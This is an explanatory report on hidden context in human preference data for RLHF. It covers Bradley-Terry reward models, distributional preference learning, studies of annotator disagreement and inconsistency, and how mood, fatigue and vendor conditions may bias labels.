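# Hidden context in human preference data and latent-variable reward models

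## What is hidden context in preference data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and mainly for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The choice depends on the answers, but also on who is choosing, how tired they are, what instructions they had and what they wanted the answer for. The training data normally don't record these other influences, which researchers call hidden context.

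### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it to answer questions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, called the reward model. Given a question and an answer, the reward model returns a single number, which is higher for the kind of answer people tend to choose. In the last step, the language model answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being adjusted is called the policy. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 questions to train its reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

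No person takes part in that last step. The policy is trained only to maximize the reward model's score, minus a penalty that grows as its answers move away from those of the model it started as. Developers add the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard for it produces answers that score well without being better. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Labs also train on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and other AI models supply many of the comparisons that once came only from people.

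An annotator, the person who supplies a comparison, may be a paid worker or an ordinary user shown two chatbot replies side by side. Either way, the record contains little information. In an early Anthropic interface, annotators talked with the model, marked their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes. Training reduced each rating to which reply the annotator preferred.

To get from wins to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person chooses a over b is

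P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap from leaking. Answer a explains at length how taps work and why washers fail, while answer b is a four-line fix. A partly trained reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks the long answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the annotator picks a, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator picks b, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability matches the observed share. If the long answer gets 80 picks in 100, the best gap is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same predictions and loss as 1.5 and 0.5, because only the gap matters.

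Those 80 picks could have different causes. Every annotator may prefer the explanation but sometimes choose the other answer by mistake. Alternatively, 80 people might always want the explanation and 20 plumbers never want it. Or the same people might want the explanation on a quiet evening and the four lines when there is water on the floor. The reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in all of these cases.

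### The formal definition

The standard theory of preference learning supposes that each output a has a utility u(a), a number for how good it is, and that annotators report it with some noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, replaced this with a utility u(a, z). Here z stands for anything that affects the comparison without being an input to the reward model. Each comparison comes with its own z, a random draw from some distribution, and the annotator picks whichever output has the higher utility under that z. The share of comparisons that a wins is then

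p(a, b) = the probability, over draws of z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z),

with ties counting as half a win. Once z is fixed, nothing about the choice is random. All the disagreement in the data comes from variation in z, which the reward model never receives, though it must still settle on one score per output.

Their illustration is an invented chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users, among other things, whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Let z record whether a user's family has a high or a low income, and let 80% of users have a high one. If the richer users all prefer other content and the poorer ones all prefer the grant, the grant wins 20% of its comparisons, and RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly; a minority lose advice on how to pay for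 college. Nothing in the data reveals the imbalance, because a comparison records which answer someone wanted and not how much depended on it. (In general, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, a standard reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, the average probability of winning against the others.)

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" lists four sources of hidden context. One is information that the annotator has and the reward model does not, such as the date. A person choosing between two dinner recipes may take the quick one on a Tuesday and the slow one on a holiday. Another is the pooling of labels that annotators made for different purposes. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains one set of comparisons by helpfulness and another by harmlessness. When a developer merges them, the purpose behind each label becomes hidden context.

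Another source of hidden context is differences between people, where z is the annotator's identity. A vegetarian and a butcher, for example, will consistently rank two stews differently. The last source is irrational or noisy judgement, as when a shopper chooses one jam this week and another the next for no reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit this case into the same formula by letting z be a set of random errors, one for each output, that are added to the person's underlying utilities.

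Calling a random slip "context" stretches the word. The drawback of so broad a definition is that the formula treats a lapse of attention the same way as a preference that someone would defend. The definition still has a limit, however. For any fixed z, the utilities rank all outputs, so no mixture of z's can make a beat b, b beat c and c beat a every time. Lambert warns in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that complex preferences can form such cycles. To produce a cycle that holds every time, z would have to depend on which pair is shown, as when an answer seems long-winded only beside a short one.

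### How long hidden context lasts

The formula gives the same p(a, b) whether z changes every minute or has been fixed since childhood. In practice, hidden context can last for very different lengths of time. A misreading distorts one judgement. A bad mood, a looming deadline or a particular set of instructions may affect a whole session. Someone who is planning a wedding or learning to program has unusual needs for months, and a person's first language or religious convictions may shape their choices for a lifetime.

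In this report, a trait is hidden context that stays with a person across sessions, such as lasting taste or values. A state is hidden context that changes within a person, such as mood, fatigue or current purpose. The plumber's impatience with explanations of washers is a trait, while the householder's is a state because it comes from having water on the floor.

Whether an annotator's preference looks like a stable trait or a temporary state depends partly on how long the data collection runs. Lambert says a contract for human comparisons typically takes six weeks to deliver. An annotator who spends those six weeks learning to program will prefer patient, beginner-level answers in every batch. In the data, this preference will look exactly like a trait, though it may be gone a year later.

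How long hidden context lasts matters a great deal for variational preference learning (VPL), which infers something about a person from several of their comparisons and then uses it to score outputs for them. If VPL inferred a temporary state, its later scores may reflect a mood or purpose the person no longer has. Duration matters little for distributional preference learning (DPL), which, roughly, only measures how widely judgements of an output vary.

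### Which states leave a mark

Many states leave no trace in comparisons at all. Suppose that a state raises or lowers the utility of every output by the same amount, so that u(a, z) = v(a) + c(z), where v(a) is the part that belongs to the output and c(z) the part that belongs to the state. Then

u(a, z) − u(b, z) = v(a) + c(z) − v(b) − c(z)
= v(a) − v(b).

The annotator's state cancels out of the comparison. A cheerful annotator who likes both answers about the tap one point more than usual has utilities of 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 1.5 and 0.5, and picks the same answer. Had the interface asked for ratings out of five, the good mood would have raised them. Traits can cancel in the same way, so a habitually harsh judge and a habitually generous one can produce identical comparisons. The cancellation also hides whether the annotator thought both answers were bad, which a developer might want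 to know.

An annotator's state affects a comparison only if it changes the difference in utility between the two outputs. If hurry takes 2 points off the long answer and nothing off the short one, the gap goes from +1 to −1 and the annotator's choice flips. If hurry takes off only 0.6, the long answer is still ahead by 0.4, so the choice stays the same under the definition above, where the higher utility always wins. But real annotators are noisy, and if their noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the long answer's chance of winning drops from 73% to 60%. Fatigue might instead make people care less about every distinction. If it halves all the gaps, no ranking changes, but the 73% falls to 62% and the labels become more random.

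An annotator's mood affects the comparison only if it makes them favour one of the two answers or changes how sharply they tell the answers apart. Showing that moods alter how much people enjoy what they read does not establish either effect.

### Older models of choice

None of this began with language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one person, shown the same pair of handwriting samples on different occasions, does not always prefer the same one. He inferred that the impression each sample makes must fluctuate around a typical value. His law relates the distance between two typical values, S₁ and S₂, to the results of comparisons:

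S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the share of wins for the first sample, converted to units of standard deviation. The two σ's measure how much each impression fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. Thurstone pointed out that someone in a mood "slightly more generous and tolerant" than usual will think better of both samples at once, which makes r high. If the two σ's are equal and r is 1, the expression under the root is zero and the fluctuations drop out of the comparison, which is the same cancellation as before in different notation.

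Thurstone also applied the law to two kinds of data that loosely match states and traits. In his Case I, a single observer judges the same pairs many times, so all the variation is within one person. In Case II, each member of a group judges each pair once, so there is also variation between people. He thought the same equation could safely be used for Case II unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the samples, as the college chatbot's users are.

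Thurstone, and the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, treated choice itself as probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the subject, instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the uncertainty to the analyst's lack of information about the person choosing. In his model, as described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a traveller's utility from taking the bus has one part common to everybody with the same recorded age, income and so on, and another part specific to that traveller, which the analyst cannot observe. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden described a tipping point in the distribution of tastes and said that the people nearest it switch when the cost of one option changes. Apart from its notation, McFadden's model is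 close to u(a, z).

McFadden also showed that the choice probabilities take the logit form when the unobserved part is drawn independently for each option from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. With two options, the logit form is the Bradley-Terry model. A standard reward model therefore already allows for hidden context, but only the kind that affects each output independently. Hurry is not of this kind, because it counts against all long answers together. Neither is a division of annotators into two camps.

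The economists' remedy was the mixed logit model, which gives each subpopulation its own logit formula and then averages over the subpopulations. McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, showed that such a mixture can approximate any well-behaved random-utility model as closely as one likes. A reward model has the same structure if its score depends on an unobserved variable z and it uses the Bradley-Terry formula for each value of z. But economists, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes, have mostly been interested in aggregate outcomes, such as the fraction of a population that picks a given option. A transport planner who learns that 80% of people will drive and 20% will take the bus can provide for both, but a chatbot has to give one answer to the person who asked, so it helps to know which group that person belongs to and whether this will change.

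## How much do preference labels vary between people and within one person?

Developers often have several annotators judge the same pair of answers, which makes it possible to measure disagreement between people, though many keep only the majority's choice. They hardly ever have one annotator judge the same pair twice, so the evidence on how much a person's own judgments change comes from two datasets that happen to contain near-repeats and from an experiment about kidney transplants.

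### Disagreement between annotators

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two 2024 datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked which answer they slightly or significantly preferred, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the differences between the scores.

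*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The public release of HelpSteer2 shows less disagreement because its makers removed the most disputed samples.

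Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so squared disagreement was 73% of the level expected by chance in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2.

Low agreement can come from labeling mistakes as well as from different tastes. If everyone agrees on which answer is better but picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time, four annotators will be unanimous on only 66% of pairs.

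To find out whether mistakes were the main cause of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned each pair one or more likely reasons. Three of them labelled the same pairs independently, and their agreement was moderate (kappa just under 0.6).

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
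| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences, not their errors. The table makes pure carelessness unlikely as the main cause. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. Each annotator also judged a pair only once, so we can't tell from the labels whether a taste for short answers is a lasting trait or a temporary state. Standard reward models miss this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues used the gap between a model's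 scores for the two answers to pick out diverging pairs, they did slightly worse than guessing.

If lasting differences between people caused most disagreement, facts about the annotators might help to predict it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), with borderline requests deliberately over-represented. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. Features of the annotators, including education, politics, values and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3%, or about 7% when the analysis allowed them to interact. Lasting differences may still matter much more than that, since two people with the same age, schooling and politics can have opposite tastes all their lives, but a developer can't measure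 those tastes with a questionnaire of this kind.

People disagree about which chatbot is best. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose themselves, often controversial ones. In the representative American sample, even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% expected by chance.

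### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Political scientists observed unstable answers long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often correlated only weakly. He inferred that many of them had no opinion and answered because they were asked. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes.

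The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In gambling experiments, for example, people chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Patients and doctors may likewise react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

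For a constructed preference, z in u(a, z) includes the considerations the annotator has in mind, and the label contains information about what the person wants only under those conditions. If the label reflects a non-attitude, z is just random error and the label contains no information about what the person wants.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, brought these ideas to annotation. They sort responses into four types:

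- *Non-attitudes*, which they would exclude or give less weight.
- *Constructed preferences*, which they would interpret with caution while improving how developers ask the question.
- *Measurement artifacts*, such as a misread answer or a misunderstood scale, which call for a better interface or better screening.
- *Genuine preferences*, which may still be unsettled but are suitable for training.

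Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than giving an opinion on public policy, which means many labels probably reflect stable preferences. They also point out that retesting can't detect when annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can give consistent labels while answering different questions.

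### Near-repeats in two datasets

To estimate how common unstable responses are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person in PRISM and PluriHarms. They measured similarity with embeddings and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

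Both figures probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because the replies differed.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, and its 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, the two prompts differ in substance. For instance, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. An annotator who rates the second request 20 points more harmful counts towards the 240, even though the paper's appendix classes that response as consistent. About 106 of the 240 are consistent by the appendix's definitions.

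On the three equivalent pairs, which give a fairer estimate, 29% of responses differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems that mentioned "boron control systems", and 0 to one that mentioned "boron levels". On two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

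Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar pairs, compared with a pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures can differ this much because the pooled rate weights every pair equally, whereas the median weights every annotator equally. Suppose one annotator is inconsistent on 9 of 90 pairs, and two others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5. The pooled rate is 15%, but the median annotator's rate is 60%.

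The two figures more likely describe different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. So many pairs are unlikely to all be true repeats. PRISM participants received up to four replies, from different models, to the opening message of each of 8,011 conversations. Pairing those replies with one another would alone give up to 48,000 pairs. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score each reply, so scoring two different replies to the same message 15 points apart is not inconsistent. If the larger pool consists mostly of such pairs, the 56.4% mainly measures ordinary preference.

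### Identical replies with different scores

One PRISM annotator wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This is one of 44 cases Ghafouri and colleagues selected in which the prompt, reply and model were identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Because the cases were selected for their large differences, the set can't be used to estimate how often people are inconsistent.

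They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, an annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other. A reader could reasonably find that reply balanced or evasive. In one of the artifacts, the reply only repeated the user's question, and it got 47 one time and 1 the other.

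These labels are the researchers' interpretations of the content. When coding the exchanges, they assumed that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting, which largely explains why all 18 generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

PRISM's design may also explain some of the cases. Kirk and colleagues write that participants scored all the replies to a message together, so the same plain greeting might score lower beside three livelier ones than beside three dull ones. After the opening message, participants saw two replies at a time, both from the model they had rated highest, and the two could be word-for-word the same. One annotator gave 100 and 50 to identical replies that referred to earlier advice about investing. The same conversation is unlikely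 to have taken place twice, so the two copies probably appeared together and the annotator moved one slider to mark a choice.

Both datasets also consist of ratings, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. PRISM participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise to each person's ratings. If participants became more generous overall during the task, that would also count as inconsistency here, although it would cancel out in comparisons.

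### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency changes the collective judgment of what is harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as they would in a random group.

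Annotators with below-median ratios rated the prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than those with above-median ratios. Inconsistent annotators therefore tended to be more lenient, and averaging over more annotators would not remove this bias. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the result for 18.6% of prompts.

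The paper's appendix supports a smaller number. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure seems to add the effects of these two opposite filters, since together they make 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

The ratio may also measure how much an annotator distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones, rather than inconsistency. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to contain both kinds. An annotator who rates mild prompts about children much lower than severe ones will have a high variance within that theme. One who gives 95 to anything that mentions a child will have a low variance and a high average, which could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve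 a reward model. Whether stricter judges deserve more weight is a separate question.

Annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. In their statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. Screening out a few unreliable annotators would therefore leave most of the inconsistency in place.

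### The same choice on different days

The best evidence on comparisons comes from research outside chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including dependants, past crimes, time on the waiting list and age-related features such as life years gained. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

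The same six of those comparisons appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients each time so that participants would not recognize the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks in them. The results cover only those 404, who may well be more careful than typical annotators.

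For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues measured how often each person departed from their own more frequent answer. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison. This measure gives a lower number than counting how often two of a person's answers differ. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a departure rate of 20%, but two of their answers picked at random would differ more than a third of the time. People were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient and least consistent when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

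This design could have shown how long the causes of instability last, but Keswani and colleagues combined changes within a session and changes between sessions in one figure. If people changed their answers as often within one session as between sessions, momentary noise would be enough to explain the instability. If they changed more often between sessions, a state that lasts for a whole session, such as mood or fatigue, would become a plausible cause, as would slower changes in their views.

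The closest they come is a comparison of whole sessions. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session and checked how well the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Gradual change would produce this decline, but a mood that starts afresh each session would not, because sessions two days apart would then differ as much as sessions a week apart. Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired or may have been working out what they thought.

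Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were unstable both in their repeated answers and in their session models with the 147 who were stable in both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group for neural networks trained on each person separately, and 5 points higher for a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers together. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict a choice that the person makes differently each time. But the unstable group's errors also tended to grow with the number of questions since training, in three of the four sessions used for training, which suggests that some of these people's preferences had changed.

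### Could it just be inattention?

People who stop paying attention will give inconsistent answers whether or not they have stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and because they vary with the wording and the type of content.

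The first point has some merit, but attention lapses, and passing a check shows only that someone was alert when it appeared. The second is weaker. In PRISM, the link with content comes from cases that the researchers classified partly by content. Careless people would also reverse their choices far more often on close calls, even with the same amount of noise. If an annotator's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they pick the lower-scored option 5% of the time when the two scores differ by 3, and 27% of the time when they differ by 1.

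This also limits what we can conclude from the kidney study, where answers to harder comparisons were less stable. Random noise would produce the same pattern, although Keswani and colleagues take it as a sign that instability is not just noise. Their data on response times are more informative. People who took longer over the repeated comparisons were, if anything, slightly less consistent, which careless clicking doesn't easily explain. But among people with unstable answers, those whose session models also kept changing answered faster than the rest, so haste may explain some of the instability.

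## Do mood, fatigue and working conditions change the labels?

A person who picks one answer on Monday and the other on Wednesday may have been tired on one of those days, or upset by something they had just read. Psychologists have tested whether such states alter judgements in general, but hardly anyone has tested whether they alter the comparisons used to train reward models. For these comparisons, the most developed account is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

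### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful annotation work changes what annotators prefer. A *rater state shift* is their term for a lasting, systematic change in an annotator's feelings, attention or self-regulation during the work. The shift becomes a *rater state confound* when the recorded label reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of the answers. *Correlated rater state bias* occurs when such confounds shift the overall preferences and are correlated across annotators, perhaps because the annotators work for the same vendor on the same schedule.

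In their model, an answer's score depends on the annotator's state, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of each choice within that state. The reward model fits the average of these chances over the states annotators were in when they labeled. This is hidden context where z is only the annotator's state, except that choices are still partly random once the state is known.

Comparing answers about abuse or suicide might strain annotators. They might also bring strain from other work, if a vendor moves them between ranking answers and labelling harmful content. But the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that it doesn't show that strain carries over into preference labels.

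Their guess is that annotators under strain favour answers that comfort the user immediately, validate without conditions and put off giving advice. From this they derive five predictions:

- The more distressing content annotators have seen, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
- Models trained on their labels show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
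- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and become similar on neutral ones.
- On prompts about distress, affected models spend much more of the answer on validation than on redirecting the user to help or coping strategies.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as a user's mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support where others would give a stock refusal.

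Only the first prediction is about annotators, and testing it requires records that companies don't publish. The other four are about finished models, and a company could produce much the same pattern by deliberately making its chatbot warmer towards people in distress.

The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety, and collect at least five answers to every prompt. Software would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. For a pilot, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose three successive training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training, so the pilot might detect a style inherited from GPT-4o but could not trace it to any annotator's state. They present the pilot as a test of the measuring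 instrument and have not yet reported results.

### Why averaging removes some states and not others

Suppose rested annotators choose a long answer over a short one 55% of the time. Some annotators are in a state that lowers this to 35%, and an equal number are in a state that raises it to 75%. The average is still 55%. If the states are independent, they only add noise, and the observed share gets closer to 55% as labels accumulate.

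The cancellation is less exact if the states balance in the scores instead of the probabilities. If the score gap is 3 half the time and −1 the other half, it averages 1. The first answer is still chosen more often than the second, but 61% of the time instead of the 73% that a constant gap of 1 would give.

Now suppose that 30% of the labels come from tired annotators who favour the shorter answer, choosing the long one only 35% of the time, and that no opposite state balances them. The long answer's expected share is

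0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.49.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write this as p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the share without the state, f is the fraction of labels made in that state and δ is the change the state causes. Here fδ is 0.3 × (−0.20), or −6 percentage points, regardless of the number of labels.

| Independent labels | Expected share for the long answer | Bias | Range containing 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
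| 1,000 | 49% | −6 points | 45.9% to 52.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 49% | −6 points | 48.9% to 49.1% |

The developer can't tell which answer is ahead from 1,000 labels, but with a million can be almost certain that it is the short one, even though rested annotators prefer the long one.

Training can enlarge the difference. In this example, the long answer's score minus the short answer's falls from +0.20 to −0.04, a change of −0.24. At the theoretical optimum, a change of Δr in this gap multiplies the policy's odds of giving the long answer over the short one by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, those odds fall by a factor of 11.

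These numbers are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also use assumed numbers in their illustrations, but milder ones, with 10% or 20% of labels affected and shifts of 10 or 15 points.

### When annotators share a state

A bad week at one vendor can affect hundreds of annotators at once, in which case their labels contain less independent information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow from Leslie Kish. If N annotators work in equal clusters of n and give one label each, the effective number of independent labels is

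N_eff = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between labels from the same cluster. With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and N_eff is about 48. With ρ = 0.2 it is about 25.

Hiring more people at the same vendors barely helps. With five clusters and ρ = 0.1, N_eff cannot exceed 50, however large the clusters are. The developer would have to add clusters, for example by using more vendors or spreading the work over more weeks. Nobody has measured ρ among RLHF annotators, so the true loss could be much smaller.

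Correlation makes the average less precise without altering the expected shift fδ. But a developer usually collects a dataset only once, so if the largest vendor had a bad month, the developer is left with that error, even though it might have gone the other way in a different month.

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found a shared influence on scores that averaging across workers reduced but did not remove. Crowd workers scored machine translations on a 100-point scale, and everyone who worked on a given set of 100 saw the translations in the same order. Translations that followed a bad one got lower scores than translations that followed a good one. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations for a single worker's scores, 0.14 for the average of five workers, and still 0.12 for the average of fifteen.

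The remedy is to give each worker a separate random order. The previous item still affects each score, but the effects are then independent across workers and shrink when the scores are averaged.

### Order and position

In that translation task, workers scored a translation higher when its neighbours were good and lower when they were bad. Mathur and colleagues found the reverse in two tasks with yes-or-no answers, where competent workers repeated their previous answer less often than the correct answers warranted. They suggest that workers expected the answers to alternate, or judged each item by contrast with the one before.

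Two evaluations found little sign that people comparing two answers habitually choose the one on the left. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judges on multilingual material, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped, and people were more than 90% consistent on average. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on long videos, three people judged each of 152 pairs of answers in random positions and favoured neither side. However, 93% of their ratings went to the answer the researchers intended to win, and position might matter more when the choice is less easy.

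### Time on task

If fatigue changes labels, they should drift as the work goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) tracked three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over seven batches. They also gave longer runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot. The students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

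Agreement depended most on timing. It was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and judge borderline cases similarly.

There are simpler explanations. The students were supposed to work independently, but all three reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may have been sitting together and talking. Later batches also took longer to finish, with more time between the students' labels, so it is hard to separate the effects of timing and duration. Runs of identical labels, which might suggest labeling without attention, grew from an average of about 1.4 labels to at most 1.9. Randomly ordered tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels would give runs of about 1.6, so a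 modest change in that mix could account for much of the increase.

Mathur and colleagues, by contrast, found that practice helped. Among good workers, the influence of the previous translation was about a third as strong at the end of a set of 100 as at the start.

One annotator's labels do seem to reflect a state that lasted a whole day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people marked the passages they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, whereas fatigue that built up during the work would have changed it. But this is a single person, and the second batch was labelled after the first had been analysed, which could have changed the annotator's standard.

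In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and chose the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Temporary states such as mood or fatigue could explain much of this inconsistency, but so could ordinary indecision.

Outside annotation, the evidence for decision fatigue is weaker than commonly assumed. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for it in the judgements of health professionals at a national telephone advice service and did not find it. They note that most earlier studies analysed existing sequences of decisions without preregistering a hypothesis.

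### Judges before lunch

The best-known of those sequences comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The result became a standard example of how hunger or tiredness can sway even experts.

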